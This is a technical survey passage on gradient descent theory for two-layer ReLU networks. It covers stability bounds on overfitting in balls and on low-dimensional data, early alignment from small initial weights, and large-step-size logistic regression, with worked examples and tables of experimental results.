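The proof splits the ball into a thin outer shell of thickness $\epsilon$ and the interior. The shell holds a share of the data of order $\epsilon$, so even in the worst case it adds at most order $\epsilon$ to the gap. In the interior, $g$ is at least of order $\epsilon^{d+2}$, so dividing the roughness limit by $\epsilon^{d+2}$ gives a limit on the unweighted sum of slope changes. Known results then bound the gap there. A thinner shell adds less to the gap but weakens the limit on the interior, and the best compromise is $\epsilon=n^{-1/(2d+2)}$.

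No analysis can prove a rate faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ for all stable solutions. The argument uses caps so small that each contains about one training point on average, so their height $h$ is of order $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. As many caps as will fit are placed side by side around the surface, and each has its own neuron with a peak of 1 or −1. One such neuron adds about $h^{d+1}$ to the weighted roughness, because its slope is $1/h$ and $g$ is of order $h^{d+2}$. All the neurons together still add a negligible amount, so every pattern of peaks satisfies the stability condition.

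By chance, a fixed proportion of the caps contain no training point, so the data don't determine whether the peaks in these caps point up or down. Together the caps fill a share of the ball of order $n^{-2/(d+1)}$, which is also the order of the error that no method can detect.

The next table translates the rates into the amount of extra data needed to halve the gap, ignoring constants and logarithms.

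| Dimension | Upper bound on the gap | Extra data to halve it | Lower bound on the gap | Extra data to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times | n^(−1) | 2 times |
| 5 | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 20 | n^(−1/42) | 4 trillion times | n^(−2/21) | about 1,400 times |

The true worst case lies between the two bounds, which are very far apart in 20 dimensions. But even the lower bound drops below 0.1 only with about 1,000 samples in five dimensions and 30 billion in 20. Weight decay avoids this problem, since Liang and colleagues cite a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$ for low-norm solutions in any dimension.

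An exact fit to noisy labels has no training error and a test error of at least $\sigma^2$, so the gap between them is at least $\sigma^2$. The upper bound shows that this gap goes to zero for stable solutions as $n$ grows, so those with bounded predictions must eventually stop interpolating. This holds in a ball of any fixed dimension, as it does on a line. In high dimensions, however, the theorem gives no reason to expect it at any realistic sample size.

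### Experiments in a ball

Liang and colleagues trained a network of 2,048 neurons on 512 samples from a ten-dimensional ball. The true function was linear, and the noise had variance 1. With $\eta=0.9$, the sharpness oscillated around $2/\eta\approx2.2$. Each neuron ended up active on at most about 10% of the data but kept large weights, and the error against the true function was 1.105. A second run used $\eta=0.01$ and weight decay. All neurons stayed active, their weights stayed small, and the error was 0.055.

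These runs show that a large step size alone failed to prevent overfitting in a case where a network with small weights could do well. Two things changed between the runs, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

Other runs varied one factor at a time. With 512 samples and $\eta=0.5$, increasing the dimension from one to six lowered the training loss but raised the error against the true function. It also raised the share of neurons that survived training from zero to 65%. In five dimensions, increasing the step size while shortening training in proportion made more neurons specialise in small subsets of the data and increased the weights of the neurons that remained active. Larger steps thus encouraged shattering in five dimensions, although they had smoothed the function in one dimension.

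Liang and colleagues also varied the number of samples $n$ from 32 to 512. With $\eta=0.2$, the error fell more slowly with $n$ as the dimension rose, and in five dimensions it fell only as $n^{-0.1}$. With weight decay and $\eta=0.01$, it fell faster than $n^{-0.5}$ in every dimension they tried. In a similar five-dimensional test with less noise, large steps gave worse results than small ones.

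Liang, Cloninger and colleagues kept the dimension at five and trained on four distributions that look the same in every direction but differ in how far the points lie from the centre. The share of points in the outer tenth of the radius ranged from 79% in the most spread-out distribution to 0.001% in the most concentrated. The error fell faster with $n$ when the points were more concentrated near the centre. This matches the theory, whose upper and lower bounds both improve as data move away from the surface.

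### Why low-dimensional structure restores the protection

Images and other real data have many coordinates, but these are strongly correlated, so the data often lie close to sets of much lower dimension. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues model this with a mixture of $J$ balls, each inside its own $m$-dimensional flat subspace of the input space. They prove that the generalisation gap of stable solutions is then at most of order

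$$n^{-1/(2m+4)} ,$$

so the exponent depends on $m$ and not on the number of coordinates $d$. For data on lines, $m=1$, and halving this bound takes 64 times as much data whether $d$ is 10 or 500.

A neuron has far fewer ways to isolate points in such data. On any one subspace, only the component of its input weights along that subspace matters. A crease in 50 dimensions can have any orientation, but it crosses a given line at a single knot (unless it misses the line or contains it). To isolate a point in the middle of the line, the network still needs several neurons to form a spike, as with one-dimensional inputs.

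To test this, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues repeated the sphere experiment with the same network, initial weights, step size of 0.4 and number of samples (2,000), but placed the inputs on 20 randomly oriented lines through the same 50-dimensional space. This time GD did not fit the noise. The error against the true function ended at 0.07, compared with 1.02 on the sphere, although the sharpness oscillated around 5 in both runs. In the run with lines, many neurons were active on 10–40% of the data, so different examples shared them.

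The roughness estimate for one dimension explains this result fairly well. Each line holds about 100 points, and fitting their noise exactly would require a weighted roughness of about 300 if the line were the whole dataset. But a neuron can be active on only one line, which holds a twentieth of the data. Since $g$ contains the square of this share, the weighted roughness required for each line falls by a factor of 400, to about 0.75. The 20 lines together require about 15, far above the limit of $1/\eta-\tfrac12=2$ for an exact fit.

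The same estimate is proportional to $n^2/J^3$, so spreading the 2,000 points over 40 lines would reduce it to about 1.9, and the roughness limit would no longer rule out interpolation. The protection against interpolation therefore depends on how densely the points fill each line, as well as on the lines' low dimension.

The theorem guarantees much less than the experiment shows. Its bound includes a factor of $J^{4/m}$, which is 160,000 for 20 lines, and its constants may depend on $d$. But when Liang, Cloninger and colleagues placed 20 lines in spaces of 10, 50, 100 and 500 dimensions, the error fell with $n$ at almost the same rate in each.

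### Handwritten digits against Gaussian noise

Real images don't lie exactly on lines or planes, so Liang, Cloninger and colleagues also compared MNIST digits with random inputs. In both cases they used 30,000 inputs with 784 coordinates, labeled them with the same fixed ReLU network, and added noise of variance 1 to the labels. They then trained 512 neurons with $\eta=0.2$.

On Gaussian inputs, which lie close to a sphere in high dimensions, GD fit the noise within a few hundred steps. On MNIST, the training loss and the error against the true function both fell at first. The error began to rise only after thousands of steps, and overfitting was still mild after tens of thousands. After 5,000 steps, the largest errors were at points of low half-space depth, where a stable solution can bend sharply.

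GD fits noise much more slowly on MNIST than on Gaussian inputs in these runs, but the runs don't rule out that it would eventually interpolate. Part of the difference in speed could come from the scale of the inputs, because longer inputs produce larger gradients. A Gaussian input with 784 coordinates has a typical length of 28, while an MNIST image is much shorter because most of its pixels are black.

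Liang, Cloninger and colleagues use the same idea to explain why networks fit Gaussian noise images faster than real images with random labels, as Zhang and colleagues observed. The labels are unrelated to the images in both cases, so the difference must come from the inputs.

### Convolutional and deeper networks

Convolutional networks may resist shattering because each neuron reads only a small patch of the image. A three-by-three patch of greyscale pixels has nine dimensions, while a whole MNIST image has 784. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) extends the roughness analysis to such networks and concludes that these sparse connections are the only architectural feature needed for this resistance. Convolutional networks also use the same weights at every position, but this only determines whether one limit applies to patches from all positions together or each position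 has its own.

The evidence for deeper networks is experimental and less reassuring. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the sharpness reached $2/\eta$, they split the run into two copies, one with step size $\eta$ and one with $\eta/2$. They compared the copies at equal values of step size times number of steps.

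With the squared loss, the copy that stayed at the edge of stability made faster progress on 50 artificially distorted images and 50 mislabeled images, but slower progress on typical images and those near the class boundary. The distorted images benefited only if the distortion moved them all in the same direction. In a smaller controlled test, such a group of outliers produced rarely active neurons with large weights, much like those in neural shattering.

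Kwag and colleagues found similar trade-offs in convolutional networks and ResNets, though the effect weakened with more classes. Their experiments measured which examples GD learns faster, not whether it can interpolate a large noisy dataset. But faster progress on wrong labels suggests that the edge of stability does not always protect against noise.

No theorem yet describes how limiting a deep network's sharpness restricts the function that each layer computes. Each hidden layer also changes the geometry of the data, so inputs that are hard to shatter could become easy to shatter in later layers, or the reverse. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues raise the possibility that batch normalisation speeds up training by spreading the data more evenly in all directions, which would also make the data easier to memorise. They leave this question for future work.

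## Can interpolation fail even when the step size is very small?

Interpolation can fail even with very small steps if the network starts from small weights. Under gradient flow, the limit as the step size goes to zero, no minimum is too sharp to reach, but a ReLU network of any width can still fail to fit the data exactly. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved this for datasets of only three points.

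One such dataset has inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9, with labels 1, 0.1 and 1. Two neurons are enough to fit it, since $\max(0.1-x,0)+\max(x/0.9,0)$ matches all three labels. But a two-layer network with biases in its hidden layer and none at its output, trained from small weights, ends up predicting 0.7 at every point, the best straight-line fit. The theorem holds for any number of neurons, and how small the initial weights must be depends only on the data, apart from a standard scaling with width. Training fails because all the neurons that could help fit the data turn to point in the same direction before any of them grows.

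### Early alignment

Write the network as $f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\max(w_j\cdot x,0)$, where $x$ includes a constant coordinate of 1 if the neurons have biases. The initial weights have a size of about $\rho/\sqrt m$, with $\rho$ small. At first the predictions are close to zero, so the error on each example is close to its label, and gradient flow on the squared loss moves neuron $j$ approximately as

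$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}=a_j\,D_n(w_j),\qquad \frac{da_j}{dt}=w_j\cdot D_n(w_j),\qquad D_n(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,w\cdot x_i>0}y_i\,x_i .$$

The vector $D_n(w)$ adds up the inputs that activate the neuron, each multiplied by its label. Both parts of a neuron grow at a rate proportional to their current size, so it takes a time of order $\log(1/\rho)$ before they are large enough to affect the predictions. The direction changes much sooner. If $u=w_j/a_j$, the two equations give

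$$\frac{du}{dt}=D_n-(u\cdot D_n)\,u ,$$

which doesn't contain $\rho$ at all. When $\rho$ is small enough, most neurons finish turning while the network's output is still close to zero. This first phase is called early alignment. Maennel and colleagues described it in 2018 with informal arguments for infinitely small weights. Boursier and Flammarion proved it for a definite range of small weights that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

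Gradient descent turns a neuron's direction, the unit vector $w$, to increase $G_n(w)=w\cdot D_n(w)$ if its output weight is positive and to decrease it if the weight is negative. The neuron typically ends up in a direction parallel to $D_n(w)$. Most datasets that theorists have analysed have only one or two such directions. A neuron that no example activates has zero gradient, so it never moves.

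In the three-point example, the only such direction is $(0,0.7)$, which has zero slope and a positive bias. Every neuron with a positive output weight either turns toward it or stays inactive on all three points. The aligned neurons are active on all the data, so their sum is a linear function, and they grow until this function is the least-squares line.

Training can't recover from there. The labels minus the predictions are now 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A small neuron with a positive output weight would reduce the loss if it were active only on the right-hand point, but no such neuron is left. To reduce the loss, a neuron with a negative output weight would need a larger output at the middle point than its average output at the two end points. No ReLU neuron can meet this condition, because its output is a convex function of $x$.

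The failure requires each output weight to start at least as large as the neuron's input weights, which stops output weights from changing sign during training. Without this condition, the network fits the three points. But when Boursier and Flammarion tried a larger dataset that takes eight neurons to fit, training got stuck at the equivalent of five neurons even though the signs could change.

A single neuron can fail to interpolate in an even simpler way. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives an example with two inputs that have positive labels and point more than 90 degrees apart. The neuron starts out active on only one of them. Each small GD step towards fitting that example turns the neuron further away from the other one, so it never fits the other one.

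### More samples leave fewer directions

When there are few samples, the neurons may have many directions to turn to. If the inputs are all at right angles to one another, which requires $n\le d$, there are about $2^n$ of them. With many samples the number can be much smaller. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved that $D_n(w)$ approaches its expected value $D(w)$ for all directions $w$ at once:

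$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{\|w\|=1}\|D_n(w)-D(w)\|\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}\;\mathbb E\|yx\|^2} .$$

The factor $d\log n$ arises because $D_n(w)$ depends on the direction $w$ only through which examples activate the neuron. There are infinitely many directions, but $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions allow at most about $n^d$ combinations of active examples, and the logarithm of $n^d$ is $d\log n$.

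The neurons therefore turn towards nearly the same directions as they would with infinitely many samples, where the label noise averages out. Suppose that $y=\beta^*\cdot x+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $x$, and that $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely. Any neuron is then active on half of the distribution, and

$$D(w)=\tfrac12\,\Sigma\beta^*,\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^\top],$$

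whatever the direction $w$. This leaves two directions, $\Sigma\beta^*$ for neurons with positive output weights and $-\Sigma\beta^*$ for the others. A network of 10,000 neurons forms two clusters and behaves much like a network of two neurons. Two neurons have about $2d$ free parameters between them, too few to match a larger number of noisy labels.

Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that the number of directions is also small whenever a small network generates the labels.

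### A theorem for noisy linear data

For linear data with noise, Boursier and Flammarion followed gradient flow all the way to the end of training. If $n$ is at least of order $d^3\log d$ and $\rho$ is at most of order $1/d$, the network converges with high probability to

$$f(x)=\max(\beta_+\cdot x,\,0)-\max(-\beta_-\cdot x,\,0).$$

Here $\beta_+$ is the ordinary least-squares solution on the examples with $\beta^*\cdot x_i\ge0$, and $\beta_-$ is the least-squares solution on the rest. Both are close to $\beta^*$ when $n$ is large, so the learned function is almost linear. The result holds for any number of neurons, even when there are far more neurons than samples.

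After alignment, the neurons with positive output weights are active on exactly the first group of examples, and those with negative output weights on exactly the second. Within each group, the network is linear in the sum of $a_jw_j$ over the active neurons, so gradient flow solves two separate linear regressions. Once it has solved them, the errors $r_i$ satisfy $\sum r_ix_i=0$ in each group, which makes every neuron's gradient zero. No neuron is active on any other set of examples. Such a neuron would still have a nonzero gradient and could begin to fit the noise.

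The two regressions fit $d$ coefficients each, so the mean squared training error is about $\sigma^2(1-2d/n)$, close to the noise level. The error against the true function is of order $d/n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. The network predicts well because training did not reach a global minimum.

Some of the theorem's assumptions are mild. The inputs must have a symmetric distribution with a density and light tails, and the noise must have a finite fourth moment. Three others are more restrictive:

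- The covariance $\Sigma$ must be close to the identity matrix, so that $\Sigma\beta^*$ and $\beta^*$ activate the same examples.
- No input may be nearly at right angles to $\beta^*$. More precisely, $|\beta^*\cdot x|$ must exceed $c\|x\|/\sqrt d$ for some constant $c>0$, which Gaussian inputs violate.
- Each output weight must start at least twice as large as the length of the neuron's input-weight vector.

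Boursier and Flammarion call the last two conditions "quite artificial". Without the condition on angles, there may be extra directions close to the main two. Without the condition on initial weights, a few neurons may turn so slowly that they miss the clusters and later grow to fit individual examples.

The condition on angles also explains the factor $d^3$. To keep every example on the correct side, the error in $D_n$ must be below order $1/\sqrt d$. In this model $\mathbb E\|yx\|^2$ is of order $d$, so the error is of order $\sqrt{d^2\log n/n}$, which is small enough only when $n$ exceeds roughly $d^3\log n$.

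### Experiments without the artificial conditions

Boursier and Flammarion tested the prediction on Gaussian inputs in five dimensions, with linear labels and noise of variance 0.09. They trained 10,000 neurons by SGD for 8 million steps, with $\eta=0.01$ and batches of 32. The initial weights were Gaussian and very small. (The main text gives their variance as $10^{-5}/m$ and the appendix as $10^{-5}/\sqrt m$.)

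With small training sets, the network interpolated and its test error was well above that of least squares. At around 3,000 samples, it stopped interpolating and came close to the least-squares solution, although its 60,000 parameters were more than enough for an exact fit. Boursier and Flammarion call this the optimisation threshold. The share of neurons pointing along the least-squares direction or its opposite (a cosine above 0.9 in absolute value) rose from 31% at 500 samples to 91% at 5,000.

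The appendices report similar transitions in other settings. The sample sizes below are approximate.

| Labels and dimension | Interpolation stops | Error is close to the noise level or to least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, d = 5 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Linear, d = 10 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Network of five ReLU neurons, d = 5 | 2,000 | 17,000 |

Between the first two rows, $d^3\log d$ grows about 11-fold, while the first threshold grows 5-fold and the second 27-fold. The thresholds do seem to depend strongly on dimension, but two values of $d$ are too few to determine the exponent. In the last row, there is a wide range of sample sizes at which the network no longer interpolates but still has a high test error.

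The results also held for GeLU, which is similar to ReLU but smooth, and which many language models use. GeLU networks already failed to interpolate at 500 samples, and replacing SGD with Adam made little difference.

Boursier and Flammarion did two further runs to test whether the step size caused the failure to interpolate. In one, they continued training the network from the 8,000-sample run while reducing the step size from 0.01 to about $10^{-8}$. The stability limit $2/\eta$ rose from 200 to about 100 million, but the training error only fell from 0.082 to just above 0.0815. In the other, they trained from scratch with $\eta=0.001$, and the network again ended near least squares.

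The second run is more convincing, because the step sizes in the first add up to only about 3,300, compared with 80,000 in the original training, so it can't rule out very slow progress. The error of 0.082 is also below the 0.0899 that two separate regressions would leave. Stray neurons had therefore fitted about a tenth of the noise, which is consistent with the explanation of what happens without the artificial conditions.

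### Why infinite width does not guarantee an exact fit

These results seem to conflict with a well-known theorem. Chizat and Bach (2018) proved in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* that if gradient flow converges in an infinitely wide two-layer network, it converges to a global minimum, provided the initial neurons cover every direction and the model meets some smoothness conditions.

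Chizat and Bach describe the network by the distribution of its neurons' weights, and the loss is a convex function of this distribution. If training approaches a point that isn't a global minimum, adding a small neuron in some direction would reduce the loss. Neurons that point in that direction grow exponentially, and training moves away from the point. The argument therefore needs neurons in every direction throughout training. To ensure this, they start with neurons that form a closed shell around the origin of weight space. A continuous flow can stretch and bend this shell but can't tear a hole in it.

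With a ReLU and a finite dataset, the shell can tear because a neuron's gradient jumps when the neuron becomes active or inactive on a data point. In the three-point example, a neuron that is active on none of the points never moves. A neuron just across the boundary is active on one point, which pulls it away at a speed that doesn't shrink to zero near the boundary. A gap opens between the two neurons, leaving no neuron with a positive output weight in the directions that would later be useful. With a smooth activation function, the pull would fade gradually towards such a boundary, and the slowest neurons would keep the gap from opening.

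Chizat and Bach knew that the ordinary ReLU was a problem, so they proved their theorem for a version with redefined weights. Boursier and Flammarion also cite a 2020 result by Wojtowytsch that covers ordinary ReLU networks trained on infinitely many examples. In that case the jumps average out, but there is no finite set of noisy labels to interpolate.

For smooth activation functions, the theorem doesn't establish how many neurons are enough. According to Boursier and Flammarion, infinitely wide GeLU networks should interpolate, yet 10,000 neurons were far too few in five dimensions. They suspect this is because small weights keep GeLU's inputs close to zero, where the function is nearly linear.

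Newer work on noiseless labels from a small "teacher" network also gives mixed results on whether width helps. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) found that gradient flow often got stuck when the trained network had exactly as many neurons as the teacher, and that one or two extra neurons destabilised the bad minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructed a three-neuron teacher for which a bad local minimum exists at every width of three or more, if all output weights are positive. The two results are compatible because a bad minimum can exist even if training from random starting points doesn't reach it.

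### Large steps or early alignment?

Early alignment and the instability of sharp minima both prevent interpolation when there are many noisy samples, but they predict different responses to other changes.

| Change | Instability at large steps | Early alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The step size shrinks | Exact fits become stable again | Interpolation still fails |
| The initial weights grow | The limit on sharpness stays the same | Interpolation becomes possible again |
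| The label noise vanishes | Interpolation is possible if the true function bends little enough for the step size | Interpolation is possible if the aligned neurons can represent the true function |

The evidence on step size differs between the two settings researchers have tested. In the one-dimensional experiment of Qiao and colleagues, with 30 samples, the network began to fit the noise when the step size was small. In the five-dimensional runs of Boursier and Flammarion, with thousands of samples, smaller steps made little difference. Each result fits its proposed explanation, and both mechanisms could operate in the same network.

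The prediction about initial weights has less direct support. If the weights start large enough, training is lazy, and in theory gradient flow then reaches an exact fit. Boursier and Flammarion did not test this with a large sample because it would take an extremely large number of neurons. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier and Bowditch, 2025) proves a related result for training with weight decay: bad local minima become a negligible fraction of all local minima once the width is of order $\min(n^d,2^n)$. For 100 samples in five dimensions, that is about 10 billion neurons. Even then, training from small weights can end at one of the remaining bad minima.

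Two papers from 2026 confirm the prediction for linear data without noise, which least squares fits exactly. In *When Both Layers Learn*, Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026) studied GD with a constant step size on a network of two neurons with output weights of opposite sign. A number of samples proportional to $d$ is enough for the neurons to align, grow and converge to an exact fit from small random weights. In their experiments, training got stuck only when both output weights started with the same sign.

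Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, extended this to any width, using SGD with one example per step and a constant step size. At width four or more, infinitely many exact fits have neurons aligned with neither the true direction nor its opposite. SGD started from small enough weights still brings every neuron close to one of these two directions and reaches any chosen accuracy in a finite number of steps. The theorem requires smaller initial weights and a smaller step size for higher accuracy.

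Both papers use Gaussian inputs, so early alignment doesn't depend on the artificial condition on angles. But neither includes label noise, so the proof that training doesn't interpolate noisy linear data still needs that condition.

The three-point example shows that interpolation can fail even without random noise. Its labels could be exact values of a V-shaped function, and training from small weights would still fail to fit them. Interpolation depends on whether the few directions left after alignment are enough to fit the labels.

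It's also unclear how far early alignment explains the behaviour of deeper networks. Experiments have found similar alignment in them, but *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey, describes extending the theory beyond two layers as a widely open problem. Boursier and Flammarion say that when larger models stop interpolating, the cause could be early alignment, instability, something else or a combination.

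## How does the answer change for classification?

In classification, sharpness does not put an exact fit permanently out of reach, because the usual loss gets flatter as the predictions become more confident. With two classes, the labels are $y=\pm1$, the sign of $f_\theta(x)$ is the predicted class, and networks usually train on the logistic loss:

$$L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big),\qquad m_i=y_i f_\theta(x_i).$$

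The margin $m_i$ is positive if the prediction is right, and its size measures confidence. (The cross-entropy loss extends this formula to more classes.) For large margins, the loss on an example is about $e^{-m}$, which is never zero. Interpolation here therefore means instead that the network classifies every training example correctly and its loss tends to zero as the margins grow without limit.

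The Hessian now has the form

$$H=\frac1n\sum_i s(m_i)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i)^\top-\frac1n\sum_i\frac{y_i}{1+e^{m_i}}\nabla^2_\theta f_\theta(x_i),\qquad s(m)=\frac{e^{-m}}{(1+e^{-m})^2}.$$

With the squared loss, the factor $s$ would be 1. Here it is 0.25 at a margin of 0, about 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. Larger margins need larger weights, which make the gradients of $f$ larger, but typically only in proportion to some power of the margin. The exponential decrease in $s$ eventually outweighs this growth.

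### Linear models on separable data

A dataset is linearly separable if some weight vector $w$ gives every example a positive margin $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$. Moving further along such a vector increases every margin, so the gradient is not zero at any finite point. The weights therefore grow without bound under GD.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where they go. For step sizes below a limit that depends on the data,

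$$w_t=\hat w\log t+\rho_t,$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The remainder $\rho_t$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of $\hat w$ is the max-margin direction, whose decision boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. GD finds this direction because each example pulls on the weights with a strength of about $e^{-m}$. An example with margin 10 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with margin 15, so the examples nearest the boundary soon account for almost the whole gradient.

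Neither the starting point nor the step size affects the limiting direction, but GD approaches it very slowly. The loss falls like $1/t$, while the error in the direction falls only like $1/\log t$, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why it can help to keep training long after the network reaches 100% training accuracy.

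### Why oscillation doesn't prevent convergence

Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that GD converges to the max-margin direction at any constant step size. They assume that the examples nearest the boundary span the whole dataset and that each of these nearest examples contributes to $\hat w$.

They explain the idea with two examples of the following kind. The inputs are $(0.2,1)$ and $(0.2,-1)$, and both labels are 1. With weights $(a,b)$ the margins are $0.2a+b$ and $0.2a-b$, so the max-margin direction is the $a$ axis and any $b$ is a sideways error. Starting from $(0,1)$ with $\eta=40$, GD does this:

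| Step | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 4.0 | −8.2 | 3.72 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 5.07 |
| 3 | 12.0 | −8.3 | 2.93 |
| 8 | 31.7 | 10.5 | 2.07 |
| 9 | 35.7 | −9.2 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 39.2 | 8.6 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 41.9 | −4.9 | 0.015 |
| 12 | 42.0 | −4.3 | 0.008 |

The sideways jumps can't grow without bound, because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1. Each step moves $b$ towards zero by at most 20, so even when it overshoots, $b$ stays between −20 and 20. $a$ increases at every step, since both inputs point forwards. A larger $a$ means larger margins and less curvature, and eventually the curvature is too low to sustain the oscillation. From then on, the sideways error behaves as it would under GD with a step size that shrinks like $1/t$.

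The bounded slope of the logistic loss matters. The exponential loss $e^{-m}$ is almost the same at large margins, but its slope is unbounded, and Wu, Braverman and Lee prove that GD with this loss can diverge on this kind of dataset at any $\eta\ge4$. When it does, the sideways error changes sign at every step and the loss grows without limit.

*Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the self-stabilisation that Damian and colleagues described. Its simplest example is the loss $e^{-x}y^2$. Each GD step multiplies $y$ by $1-2\eta e^{-x}$ and increases $x$ by $\eta e^{-x}y^2$. With $\eta=10$, the swings in $y$ grow while $x$ is below $\log10\approx2.3$. But large swings push $x$ forward, which lowers the curvature. Once $x$ passes 2.3 the swings shrink, and beyond about 3.0 $y$ stops changing sign. Tarmoun and colleagues derive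 convergence rates from this mechanism and check their assumptions for the logistic and cross-entropy losses on symmetric data.

If the training examples nearest the decision boundary do not span the data, large steps can leave a component in the weights perpendicular to the max-margin direction, and sometimes amplify it. GD still converges to the max-margin direction in the limit, but after any finite number of steps the weights may point noticeably away from it.

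### Larger steps can be faster

In the table, the loss dropped sharply right after the oscillation ended. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) showed in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* that this is typical. For a given separable dataset, when $\eta$ is large, the oscillation lasts at most a number of steps proportional to $\eta$. It ends once the loss drops below $1/\eta$, after which the loss falls like $1/(\eta t)$, up to logarithmic factors.

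A larger step size thus means a longer wait and a faster descent afterwards. If GD runs for $T$ steps, the best compromise is to make $\eta$ proportional to $T$, which gives a final loss of about $1/T^2$. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues also give a dataset on which the final loss is at least of order $1/T$ for every step size at which the loss never rises, so GD can get the faster rate there only if the loss rises at some point.

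For 100 examples of length at most 1 that a boundary can separate by a distance of 0.1, the guarantee requires $T$ to be at least 1.2 million steps, though Wu, Bartlett and colleagues think this can be improved. They also haven't proved that the solution is close to max-margin when $\eta$ grows with $T$. *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026) improves the rate for low-dimensional data by analyzing more closely how the oscillation ends.

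The same approach covers two-layer networks in the lazy regime at any step size, provided they are wide enough for that step size.

### When the classes overlap

If no linear boundary separates the classes and the inputs span the space, the logistic loss of a linear model has a single minimum at finite weights. The usual stability limit $\eta<2/\lambda$ then applies again, where $\lambda$ is the sharpness at this minimum.

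Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024) proved in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* that a step size below $2/\lambda$ doesn't guarantee convergence from every starting point, even though the loss is convex. With one-dimensional inputs, GD always converges if $\eta\le1/\lambda$, but for any step size between $1/\lambda$ and $2/\lambda$ there is a dataset on which GD ends in a repeating cycle from some starting points. With two or more dimensions, such datasets exist for any fixed multiple of $1/\lambda$, however small.

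These datasets rely on outliers. In one example, all labels are 1, and the inputs are 250 copies of 1, 200 copies of −1 and 15 copies of 70. At the minimum, $w$ is positive, so the outliers have large margins and hardly affect the gradient. But if GD overshoots to a negative $w$, all 15 outliers are misclassified, and their gradients move $w$ far to the right. Over several steps, $w$ comes back and overshoots again, and GD cycles through the same seven points forever. Without the outliers, GD converges from the same start with $\eta=1.5/\lambda$.

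GD may behave better on real data. Meng, Orvieto and colleagues ran it from 1,024 random starting points at each step size on two standard datasets with features between −1 and 1. They saw no clear cycles when the step size $\eta$ was below $2/\lambda$. Above $2/\lambda$, GD entered cycles whose length doubled repeatedly as $\eta$ increased, and it eventually became chaotic.

One way to remove the outliers is to make all inputs equally long. In *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression*, Meng, Goujaud and colleagues (2025) found that in one dimension this is enough for GD to converge from any start at every step size below $2/\lambda$. This still holds if the longest input is up to four times as long as the shortest.

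In two dimensions, a step size below $2/\lambda$ doesn't guarantee convergence. With the help of AI tools, they found a counterexample of 809 points on a circle, 800 of them in the same place, on which GD can end up alternating between two settings of the weights at $\eta\approx1.88/\lambda$. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, they prove convergence for every $\eta<2/\lambda$, but only for the average loss over infinitely many examples. How many samples a finite dataset would need is an open question.

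### A small ReLU network

Linear models can't fit overlapping classes exactly at any step size, but a network with enough neurons can. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, followed GD in about the smallest case. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1 with labels 1, −1 and 1, and the network is

$$f(x)=\max(wx+b,0)+\max(-wx+b,0)+g .$$

The outcome depends on whether GD stays in the region $|w|>|b|$, which contains every perfect classifier. If it does, the loss summed over the three examples falls like $5/(\eta t)$, and the decision boundaries move to $x=\pm\tfrac12$, halfway between the classes. If $b$ drops to $-|w|$ or below, both neurons are inactive on all three points. Their gradients are then zero, and this loss never gets below 1.91.

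If GD starts in the good region, it is guaranteed to stay there when $\eta\le|w_0|/2$, where $w_0$ is the initial value of $w$. This condition allows step sizes above the stability limit. For some starting points, a much larger step size raises the loss to order $\eta$ and then lowers it to an exponentially small value within two to five updates. The danger of a large step in this model is therefore that it can permanently switch off the neurons. Sharpness does not prevent GD from approaching a perfect classifier, because the curvature keeps shrinking as the margins grow.

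### Flat networks that fit any labels

Qiao and Wang show what this fading means for noisy labels. They take $n$ evenly spaced inputs on $[-1,1]$ with any labels at all, and a two-layer ReLU network that predicts $\gamma y_i$ at each $x_i$ and is almost linear in between. Some setting of the weights computes this function with sharpness at most of order

$$(n^2\gamma+1)\,e^{-\gamma}.$$

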